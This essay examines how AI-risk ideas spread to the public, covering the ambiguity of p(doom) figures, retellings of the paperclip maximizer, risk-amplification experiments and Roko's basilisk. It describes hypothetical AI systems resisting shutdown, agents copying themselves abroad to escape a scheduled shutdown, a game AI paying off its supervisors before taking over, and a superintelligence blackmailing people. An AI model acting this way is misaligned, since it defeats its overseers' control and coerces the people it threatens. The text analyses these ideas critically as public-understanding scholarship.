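# How AI-Risk Thought Experiments Spread in Public and Affect Personal Decisions

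## Thought experiments, scenarios, forecasts and risk estimates

Since the 1990s, a small group of philosophers, programmers and AI researchers has argued that artificial intelligence could one day escape human control and kill people on an enormous scale, or leave them alive with no say in their future. They argued largely through imagined cases and stories, which for years hardly anyone outside their own forums read. Those cases and stories now reach people through podcasts, news bulletins, books and social media, often with somebody's guess, as a percentage, at how likely the catastrophe is. Some people say that what they heard has changed what they study, how much they save or whether they want children.

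Most of the arguments concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built one. Roughly, the worry is that AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, and that the resulting systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, because nobody knows a reliable way to instill the right ones (the alignment problem). Almost any aim gives a capable planner a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Such a system would therefore resist correction, the argument goes, and by then people would be unable to stop it. Skeptics such as Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answer that even a very intelligent machine need not have a drive to preserve itself. Other warnings are about people using a very capable AI to make a biological weapon, which could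 happen even if the AI never resisted human control.

Writers on the subject group all of this under the term "existential risk". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it to cover both human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A world in which everyone survives comfortably as the pets of machines would probably count. Many people who encounter the term assume it means only extinction, which causes a good deal of later confusion.

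### Where the ideas came from

Much of the early discussion took place in the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason more carefully than people usually do, and they often put numbers on their beliefs. The expression "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", seems to come from this community, since its earliest known use is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on the forum in 2009. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Berkeley research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its president, Nate Soares, told NPR's Martin Kaste in 2025 that he had spent about ten years trying to make AI go well, and that it had been going poorly.

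Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, shares many members with the rationalists and has become a large funder of work on AI risk. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, counts concern about AI risk among the motivating ideologies of many founders of AI labs. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement that acknowledged a "risk of extinction from AI". Many AI developers have therefore read the same forums and picked up the same shorthand as those who warn about the technology.

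The ideas took about three decades to spread from these circles to a general audience. In the 1990s and early 2000s they circulated on mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005, gave them a base at a university. NPR profiled Yudkowsky's institute in 2011, when the subject was still science fiction, as the program's host recalled in introducing Kaste's report. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the next milestones as a Cambridge research center on existential risk in 2012, Elon Musk's remark in 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and then an open letter from AI experts. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the debate spread into interviews, blogs and podcasts. Arguments against the warnings spread mostly in the same formats, and *Examining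 Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that develops them rigorously. By September 2026, one AI researcher's resignation post had drawn over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### One worry in four forms

A *thought experiment* is an imagined case that tests or illustrates a principle. One about the worry that a capable AI system would resist being switched off might involve a machine whose only goal is to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees, and which understands the world well enough to know that it cannot heat anything while it is off. The case illustrates the principle that a harmless goal can supply a reason to resist. A good objection would show that this conclusion does not follow from the setup, or that the setup assumes too much. For example, the machine may resist only because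 it is imagined with a single goal and no regard for its owner's wishes. Pointing out that real thermostats don't resist being switched off would not answer the argument, because the thought experiment is not a prediction that such a machine will exist.

A *scenario* tells how events could unfold step by step, and its author offers it as possible or plausible. In 2029, say, a company hands its data centers over to a team of AI agents. Engineers schedule a shutdown; the agents find the memo, copy themselves to rented servers abroad and carry on. A reader can ask whether agents could really do each of these things at the point where the story needs it, and whether one step gives any reason to expect the next. If 2029 passes quietly, the scenario has not failed, since its author claimed only that things could go that way. (Authors sometimes add how likely they think their story is, and then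 they have made a forecast as well.)

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability, that somebody can later score. An example is "There is a 5% chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system outside its operators' control will have caused a thousand deaths." Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the method of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting: tie the claim to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. A prediction that an event will happen is wrong if it hasn't happened by the deadline. A probability is harder to score, because things with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. One way is to collect many forecasts and check whether about 5% of the events given a 5% chance happened. Another is to use a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened,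 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

A *p(doom) estimate*, such as "10%", is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often but not always human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation. No observation can show that 10% was right and 3% was wrong. An estimate can still contain errors, though. Anyone who gives 10% for extinction and 5% for "extinction or the collapse of civilization" has made a mistake, because the second outcome includes the first and so cannot be less likely. An estimate that never changes, whatever happens in AI, is also suspect.

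Extinction forecasts are hard to score even when they include a date. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the second person does slightly better. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to calculate the scores. Harford makes the same point and describes a project that tries to get round the problem. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which Tetlock takes part, produces forecasts for losses of increasing size, starting at a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can observe the smaller losses, which might offer some guide to the larger ones.

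People often mistake one of these forms for another, and not always through carelessness. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades at 10% to 20%. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called that figure "not grounded on science" and added that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang seems to have treated a risk estimate like a failed forecast, though the decades it covers have barely begun. Hinton's bus comparison also has a weakness, because some of its force comes from people knowing how often buses crash. I think most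 readers would agree that his argument survives only in a looser form, in which the chance need not be 10% but must be more than tiny.

People make the opposite mistake when they treat a number as more authoritative than the speaker intended. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, take "10%" from a company's safety lead as an expert estimate, although no established field has a track record of predicting such an event. Axios similarly says that people inside a lab may use the same 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce one-in-ten odds of disaster before takeoff. Axios calls the insiders' version a "probabilistic thought experiment", which adds to the confusion, because a researcher who gives 10% means that the event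 might happen and is not imagining a case to test a principle.

### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

Two people who both put p(doom) at 10% may still disagree widely about the risk, because the term has several meanings. According to King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, it can mean, among other things, the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that people die shortly after superintelligence arrives, if it arrives. King wants people who worry about AI to stop using the term.

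Estimates of p(doom) differ most in the outcome they refer to. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers specifies that he means only extinction by AI. Others also count the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of control, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes doom as "in the eye of the beholder". Benthall objects to one researcher's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and asks what could be similarly bad. He starts from a textbook formula, R = H × E × V, in which risk is the probability of a hazard times the value of what is exposed to it times how vulnerable that is. A p(doom) figure given alone specifies none of these three factors.

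Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, published several estimates in 2023 that show how much the probability depends on which outcome is meant. He gave a 22% chance that AI takes over, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has somehow irreversibly spoiled its future within those ten years. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list him at about 50%, which is close only to the last estimate. A reader who takes "doom" to mean most humans dying would therefore think his estimate was more than twice what he gave. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Christiano was warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

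Risk estimates with similar percentages are easy to confuse when they cover different time spans. The philosopher Toby Ord's well-known 10% covers a century. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for the next decade, which implies about ten times the danger per year. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's time span correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030". If the danger were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% total would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030. People also revise their own timelines. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to think the catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less.

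Some estimates also carry an "if". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute, gave 50% in October 2026 on the condition that someone creates superintelligence. To get an unconditional figure one has to multiply:

P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(doom, given superintelligence)

plus whatever chance of doom remains without superintelligence. Someone who accepts Irving's 50% but gives superintelligence only a 40% chance of arriving this century would report about 20%. Someone who expects current methods to stall could accept it too, and report 2% for the next decade. Few speakers say what they assume about laws and treaties either, though a ban that worked would presumably lower the number.

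Hinton's figures show most of these problems. In a CBS interview in March 2023 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and said it was "not inconceivable". News articles often quoted only the last two words, a practice that a LessWrong post, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, criticized. In 2024 he gave his independent impression as above 50%, and his estimate after allowing for what other people think as 10% to 20%. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports 10% to 20% as his estimate for AI taking over, which need not kill anyone, while Axios reports the same range for extinction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Hinton told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a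 wild guess."

The table sets out some figures that were in circulation in the fall of 2026.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Gold |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes over | not stated | Fortune |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | Axios |
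| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" | not stated | Axios |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | under 5% | AI kills roughly a billion people | by 2050 | Harford |

People who agreed on a definition of p(doom) would still give different estimates. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, so a minority must have given very high figures. The economists Growiec and Prettner tried to break p(doom) into four component probabilities, but they could only guess roughly at those too.

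*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents pictured AI as a tool that people can always turn off, while others pictured future AI as closer to a new species with its own drives. The least worried respondents also knew the least about the safety literature, and 63% of the whole sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that better explanation of the basic concepts should come first. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came through a single fellowship program. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical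 AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and many of that 77% must have a low p(doom).

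## How the paperclip maximizer changed as it was retold

The best-known thought experiment about AI risk is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that uses up the planet because its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The first published version is a few sentences in a short conference paper by Nick Bostrom. Since then, forum members, journalists, a game designer and a science fiction writer have retold it, and it has reached millions of people. Most of those who retold it changed something, usually how the AI got its goal or what the audience should conclude.

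### The 2003 version

Bostrom mentions paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first uses them to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have a goal that is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he describes how well-meaning programmers might cause this by making a big mistake in designing the goal system, so that the AI turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. He doesn't say what the programmers were trying to build. He also doesn't say that anyone dies, though people would presumably have nowhere left to live.

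The example illustrates two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A planner predicts what each possible action would lead to, scores those outcomes and picks the action with the best expected score:

chosen action = the action *a* that maximizes Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

Greater intelligence improves the predictions, P, and the search for actions. The scoring rule, U, is separate, so better predictions will not change it from counting paperclips to counting happy people. People who think a sufficiently intelligent being would recognize moral truths and be motivated by them will reject this claim. Caplan (2016), an economist replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky's summary of the thesis, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

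The other claim is instrumental convergence. An AI can make more paperclips if it has more metal and more computers to plan with, and it will make fewer if it is switched off or its goal changes. People can be in danger even if nobody programs the AI to be hostile. Yudkowsky told Caplan that the maximizer "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it can use.

Bostrom used the point about stable goals partly to reassure readers. He argued that a superintelligence that starts with a friendly top goal can be relied on to stay friendly, for the same reason that the paperclip maximizer would keep making paperclips. He also listed potential benefits for people, including an end to disease and an indefinite lifespan. He concluded that humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help with other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.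 Retellings rarely include any of this, and someone who knew only the paperclip example would probably guess that the paper argued against building superintelligence at all.

### The dispute over its origin and its point

Yudkowsky may have thought of the example first. On March 11, 2003, about five months before Bostrom's paper went online, he wrote to the Extropians mailing list about a hostile AI "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned it in passing, as if readers already knew the idea. But Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that began in late July and must have written it earlier, so the dates don't establish who thought of it first. Yudkowsky said on a podcast in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier post that he remembered writing.

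The rationalists' reference pages have changed how they describe who originated the paperclip maximizer. The old wiki entry, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, cites Bostrom's paper. The revision history of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* shows that an editor replaced a line about conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003 with one that credits Yudkowsky alone.

Yudkowsky's larger complaint is that people learn the wrong lesson from the popular version, in which somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too well. AI researchers would call this a failure of *outer alignment*, meaning that people gave the system the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he meant a failure of *inner alignment*, in which people try to train one goal into a system and it ends up with another. For example, engineers might try to train an AI to follow orders safely but leave it with some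 strange goal that nobody chose. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal might be to make vast numbers of tiny molecules shaped roughly like paperclips. LessWrong's *Squiggle maximizer (formerly paperclip maximizer)* explains that the forum renamed the idea to make this clearer.

The remedy differs between the two versions. If the problem is a badly chosen order, the owner can choose a better one, and a skeptic can reasonably reply that nobody would give a superintelligence such a stupid order. A better order is not enough if training doesn't reliably produce the goal the engineers intended.

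Early readers would have had trouble getting Yudkowsky's lesson from what he and Bostrom published. Yudkowsky's 2003 post doesn't explain how the AI acquired its goal, and Bostrom's "big mistake" could be of either kind. The term "inner alignment" came into use only around 2019. Yudkowsky may well have had the idea in mind all along, but people who retold the story had to supply a cause themselves, and a foolish order is the easiest to imagine.

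### A book, a game and a critique of capitalism

Bostrom himself supplied the foolish order in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI manages a factory and has the final goal of maximizing paperclip output. Yudkowsky has called the factory version a silly distortion of the original, but many readers must have got it from Bostrom. The book keeps both of the original claims and also answers people who think a limit would solve the problem. If the owner asks for exactly one million paperclips, the AI can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it always has some reason to build more equipment and count again.

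Journalists mostly kept the story's ending but simplified its cause. A magazine article headed "Frankenstein's paperclips", which appears in Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, describes an AI that "decides to amass as many paperclips as possible". It quotes Bostrom's line about the earth and space correctly. But Bostrom's machine never chooses its goal, and the word "decides" leaves out the programmers and their mistake, which are much of the point. The headline also compares the AI to a creature that turns on its maker, although Bostrom had warned against picturing such systems as humanlike.

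The retelling that may have reached the most people is *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game that Frank Lantz of New York University released in October 2017. About 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days, and most of them finished it. *On mouse clicks and paperclips* (2018) reports that the developer had counted about 1.2 million players by April 2018. *2017*, an essay on the game's history, gives a total of two million.

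The player takes the role of the AI. At first, each click of a button makes one paperclip. The player sells the paperclips, buys machines that make more, and soon invests in marketing, computing power and the stock market, because each helps make paperclips faster. The player also gives the AI's human supervisors cash to keep them content. Then the player releases a fleet of "hypnodrones", takes over, and starts turning the earth's matter into wire. The game ends when the whole universe has become 30 septendecillion paperclips (a 3 followed by 55 zeros).

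Players therefore work out instrumental convergence for themselves. They gather money and power because these are useful for making paperclips, and they get rid of humanity almost as an afterthought. Lantz thought the game also taught the orthogonality thesis, since players learn "what it means to be fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". This is only partly convincing, because people play for enjoyment and can close the browser when they stop enjoying it, so paperclips are never really their final goal.

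The game doesn't address where the AI's goal came from. Some of the probes the player sends into space abandon the goal of making paperclips and become enemies, whereas Bostrom expected a superintelligence with a clear top goal to protect that goal. Few players are likely to have noticed this difference. A reviewer for Motherboard enjoyed the game but admitted he couldn't work out what Lantz was trying to say.

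Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* said the game "reveals why AI could be a huge danger to humanity", although a game can only show what its designer put into it. Vice's *This game about paperclips will make you ponder the apocalypse* quoted the 2003 paper's passage about the well-meaning programmers, but still described the maximizer as an AI "tasked with making paperclips".

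The science fiction writer Ted Chiang turned the story into a criticism of corporations. His December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed Elon Musk's variant, in which an AI that picks strawberries covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that corporations already pursue growth and ignore every other consideration, and that technology executives imagine a superintelligence would do the same because their own companies do. Another Vice article described the game as a similar satire of greed, since players accumulate things in order to accumulate more.

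Chiang kept the single-minded pursuit of one goal and dropped the claims about intelligence. He added a culprit, which gives readers something in the present to be angry about. The essay is incomplete as an answer to Bostrom, because an executive's reasons for believing in a danger don't determine whether it is real. A company also needs customers and workers, and a government can break it up, whereas Bostrom's machine wouldn't need people and nobody could stop it.

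The computer scientist Venkat Arun retells the story with a milder ending. He accepts that the maximizer would be a catastrophe for humanity, but suggests that making paperclips endlessly might produce cooperation, conflict, evolution and "perhaps even culture" as side effects.

### Social amplification and the chain experiments

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework, the social amplification of risk, for how people's perception of a risk changes as they pass on information about it. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) describes the information as travelling through "stations", which can be individuals, media outlets or institutions, each of which may make the danger seem larger or smaller. The reaction can then have further effects, as when people stop buying a product and the fall in sales becomes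 news. The framework helps to describe such cases afterwards but doesn't by itself predict which risks will come to seem larger.

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, tested part of this in a laboratory with a version of the game of telephone. Participants discussed triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent they had known nothing about. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles on its benefits and harms. The experimenters then switched off the computer and brought in a second person, and the two talked for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. The analysis covered 15 chains of up to ten people each.

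Most of the information disappeared. Across all the conversations, the researchers identified 61 separate pieces of information. In the chain they describe in detail, the first speaker mentioned 30. Thirteen of these reached the next conversation, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People in that chain also introduced seven new pieces, two of which lasted. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as breastfeeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another.

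People also dropped positive statements faster than negative ones as the chain went on. In the researchers' fitted curves, the number of negative statements at the tenth position was about 24% of the number at the first, compared with about 11% for positive statements. Negative statements therefore became less frequent but made up a larger share of what remained.

Listeners adjusted their own views to what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues modeled this as

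new worry = old worry + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old worry)

with worry on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who starts at 0.3 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves to about 0.53. Speakers in turn tended to tilt the message toward their own opinion, though that correlation was weak (0.25). In computer simulations these two habits were enough to make a neutral message alarming after it had passed through a group of worried people. They could make an alarming one reassuring in a group that was not worried.

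Much as with the triclosan articles, retellings of Bostrom's paper kept the paperclips but soon mostly dropped the cures for disease and the case for building superintelligence. Retelling may have a stronger effect for AI than for a chemical in soap, because AI takeover fits the description of a "dread risk", one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. The evidence that dread speeds up amplification is limited, though. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) compared nuclear energy, also a dread risk, with food additives. In 14 chains of written messages, negative statements averaged 74% for nuclear energy and 65% for food additives. Their share rose significantly along the chain only for nuclear energy, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends.

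People who retell the paperclip story can look up the original, whereas people in the triclosan chains had to rely on memory, which may weaken the comparison. Jagiello and Hills tested something close to this by giving the sixth person in some chains the original articles as well as the latest message. Those people distorted fewer statements (20%, against 61% without the articles), but their messages were not significantly less negative. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction in negativity. Vice's article similarly quoted the original paperclip story and still repeated the popular version.

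Other differences matter more. A chain passes a message to one person at a time, while a book or a game can send the same version to many people, and Moussaïd and colleagues left open how such highly connected sources would change their results. Their participants were also fairly worried about chemicals to begin with, averaging about 0.65 on the scale, whereas someone who finds killer paperclips ridiculous would presumably pass on a more ridiculous version. The example may be unusually easy to laugh off, since according to LessWrong its inventors chose paperclips partly because they carry little emotional weight. It also has no dates or named companies, unlike detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*, so people have fewer details to get wrong.

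Amplification is also inconsistent. Popovic and colleagues had 146 people read articles about triclosan and then write to someone else about it. The articles worried participants less if they had just done a stressful task, and those participants also wrote less negative messages. Even among the unstressed participants, whether the messages were more negative than the articles depends on the measure. Negative statements rose from 36% of all statements in the articles to 43% in the messages, but when neutral statements are excluded, as in the 2015 experiment, the negative share fell slightly, from about 80% to 77%.

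*Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, an experiment from August 2026, found that people saw generative AI as more dangerous after coverage stressing its risks than after coverage stressing its benefits. The effect was large, accounting for about a fifth of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. But the danger was bad health advice, which people can check with a doctor.

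## Roko's basilisk and the idea of dangerous information

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist one day and did too little to help create it. The threat supposedly applies only to people who have heard of the idea. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, it made a few people worry that hearing about it could put them in danger, and it owes most of its fame to that worry. The name comes from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which an image called a basilisk kills anyone who looks at it. The argument has serious flaws, and most of the people who first read it rejected it. But LessWrong banned discussion of it for about five years, and during that time the idea reached Slate and the webcomic xkcd.

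### Two meanings of "information hazard"

People often call the basilisk an information hazard, or "infohazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and the mere idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, since a capable physicist might work out the rest. Such information may not harm the person who learns it, but it puts other people at risk.

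Some true information harms the person who learns it. One of Bostrom's examples is blackmail, which cannot work on a target who doesn't know about the threat and so has no reason to pay. The basilisk relies on the same fact, so the imagined AI punishes only people who knew about it.

In *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, Yudkowsky proposes reserving "infohazard" for information that people would rather not hear for their own sake, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. He suggests "exfohazard" for information that society would rather nobody knew, such as the smallpox sequence. One reader replied that people who work on biological defense already use Bostrom's broader sense of "infohazard". Popular usage is looser than either and covers any idea, true or not, that somebody says is harmful to hear.

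Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes harm from false information, so the basilisk would be one only if its argument were sound. A false idea can still keep people awake at night, but public discussion can show them why it is wrong, whereas public discussion of how to make smallpox would increase the danger.

### Roko's argument

Roko Mijic, who posted under his first name, was a prolific member of LessWrong and an intern at Yudkowsky's institute, the forerunner of MIRI. On July 23, 2010, he posted about how much donors should give to reduce existential risk. The post was full of the forum's jargon, and the part that became famous is about a paragraph long.

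The argument starts with a *friendly* superintelligence. Under a proposal by Yudkowsky that the forum was still discussing, such an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. It would save lives, and since about 150,000 people die every day, any delay in building it would mean many deaths it could have prevented. The AI would therefore have a reason to want people to have hurried to build it.

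Roko thought the AI might make people hurry by committing to punish anyone who had known about existential risks but had given less than all of their disposable income to reduce those risks. A utilitarian AI, which cares only about the total amount of good, might accept the suffering of some people who gave too little if this saved many more. Roko agreed that this would be unjust, but called it the "oh-so-very utilitarian" kind of injustice.

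Many of those donors might die before the AI exists. In the usual telling, the AI reconstructs them as computer simulations and punishes the simulations. This threatens the donors themselves only if a perfect copy of a person's mind would *be* that person, a view Yudkowsky had defended on the forum.

Roko used timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky was developing at the time, to argue that something an AI does in 2060, say, could influence a donor in 2010. The theory is easiest to understand through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, each player considers only what their own choice causes. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does,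 so both defect and get $1 each.

But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. The copy will do whatever you do, so you will both get $10 or both get $1, and cooperating looks better. In timeless decision theory, you choose as if you were settling the outcome for every copy of your reasoning. The copies don't need to communicate, so in principle they could be decades apart.

Roko replaced the cooperation with a threat. Imagine a donor in 2010 who understands the future AI well enough to work out exactly what it will do. If she foresees that it will punish her for giving too little, she gives more. The AI's policy then affects her decision without anything travelling back in time. People on the forum called this acausal blackmail. Reading the post was supposed to be dangerous because only someone who has thought about the AI can respond to its threat.

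Roko wanted the institute to change its plans so that a friendly AI could not use threats against the people who had tried to help. He did not conclude that people should obey such threats. As a loophole, he suggested that worried donors buy a lottery ticket and commit to donating the winnings. He reasoned that, under the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the donor would win and pay on behalf of the rest.

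### Objections to each step

One objection to the argument is that a friendly AI would be unlikely to torture people for giving too little to charity. Yudkowsky has put the probability at about zero and said that if he had expected a design to do this, he would have built a different AI. Roko could fairly have replied that he was asking for a different design. The objection also does not answer every version of the argument, because an AI with other goals might be more likely to torture people.

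The threat might not even raise money. One commenter told Roko that it was more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, and Roko replied that he sided with the mob. The science fiction writer Charles Stross objected that a superintelligence would probably emerge after earlier AIs had improved themselves many times, so anyone living now would have only a remote part in its creation. He compared the punishment to blaming Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

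Simulating the dead accurately would take an enormous amount of information about their brains, most of which no longer exists. People can also deny that a copy would be them, in which case the punishment would fall on someone else. Even then, a kind person might give in to protect the copy, as some people would pay a ransom for a stranger. And the AI wouldn't need to simulate a reader who expects to be alive when it arrives.

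The most damaging objection is that the AI has nothing to gain by carrying out the threat. By the time it exists, the donor has either helped or not, and punishing her uses up resources without changing that. A supporter of timeless decision theory cannot stop there, though, because the theory tells an agent to judge whole policies, including what other people would do if they foresaw them. The advantage to the AI of a policy of punishing, compared with a policy of sparing everyone, is

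advantage = (*p* − *q*) × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

where *V* is the value of the donor's help, *c* is the cost of punishing her, *p* is the probability that she helps if the AI's policy is to punish, and *q* is the probability that she helps if its policy is to spare her. Say her help is worth 1,000 units and punishment costs 10. If the threat raises the chance that she helps from 10% to 20%, the policy gains the AI 100 units and costs it 8, so punishing is worthwhile.

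If she ignores threats on principle, *p* and *q* are both 10%, the first term disappears, and the AI loses 9 units by having the policy. An AI that could predict her well enough to threaten her would also predict that she would ignore the threat, so it would have no reason to make it. Yudkowsky gave this answer in his first reply to Roko, although he admitted that nobody had yet proved it formally.

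Someone too anxious to ignore a threat has a further defense, because *p* and *q* can differ only if she can tell which policy the AI has. Nobody could tell in 2010, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that no one knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. A frightened reader is responding to an AI she imagines, and she would be just as frightened if the real one, should it ever exist, left her alone.

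### Pascal's wager and the many-gods objection

Many people have noticed that the argument resembles a religious one, and the anthropologist Beth Singler has studied the basilisk as a form of implicit religion. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people who cannot tell whether God exists should live as if he does, because believing risks little and not believing risks eternal punishment. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* points out that both arguments assume a vengeful Almighty. Roko's version has no heaven, and it requires people to give all their spare money.

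It does not help much to reply that the whole thing is very unlikely. Roko later mentioned probabilities of around 1 in 500, and a 1-in-500 chance of something bad enough can outweigh a certain but modest cost. The usual answer to Pascal is that he considered only one god. There might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, there might be an AI that punishes everyone who helped to build the basilisk. If the punishment is equally bad in both cases, then

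expected benefit of helping = (P(AI that punishes non-helpers) − P(AI that punishes helpers)) × size of punishment

and this is zero if neither AI is likelier than the other. Yudkowsky raised the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion, and in 2020 Roko himself said that the many-gods objection refutes the basilisk.

However, the two probabilities would have to match very closely. Somebody might think an AI that favors its helpers is slightly more likely, since people who build an AI presumably want help, and a large enough punishment would make that difference decisive. The objection about incentives is stronger because it removes the reason to expect the first kind of AI at all.

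Unlike the God of Pascal's wager, the basilisk would also exist only if people built it. If everyone refused, there would be nothing to fear, but each person who gives in makes it a little more likely to be built, which increases the threat to everyone else.

### The deletion and the ban

According to Roko's post, the idea had already given one person at the institute terrible nightmares before the forum's readers saw it. Later accounts tend to omit this. Yudkowsky replied by calling Roko an idiot and telling him, in capital letters, not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him. He said he was banning the post so that it would not give people nightmares or give a distant AI a motive to follow through on the blackmail, though he doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk.

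According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and all its comments within four hours. He left a notice saying that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that he would delete any further comments on the subject. Roko removed the rest of his own posts and left, returning briefly some months later to say he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. Another user threatened to email right-wing bloggers every time a moderator censored a post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

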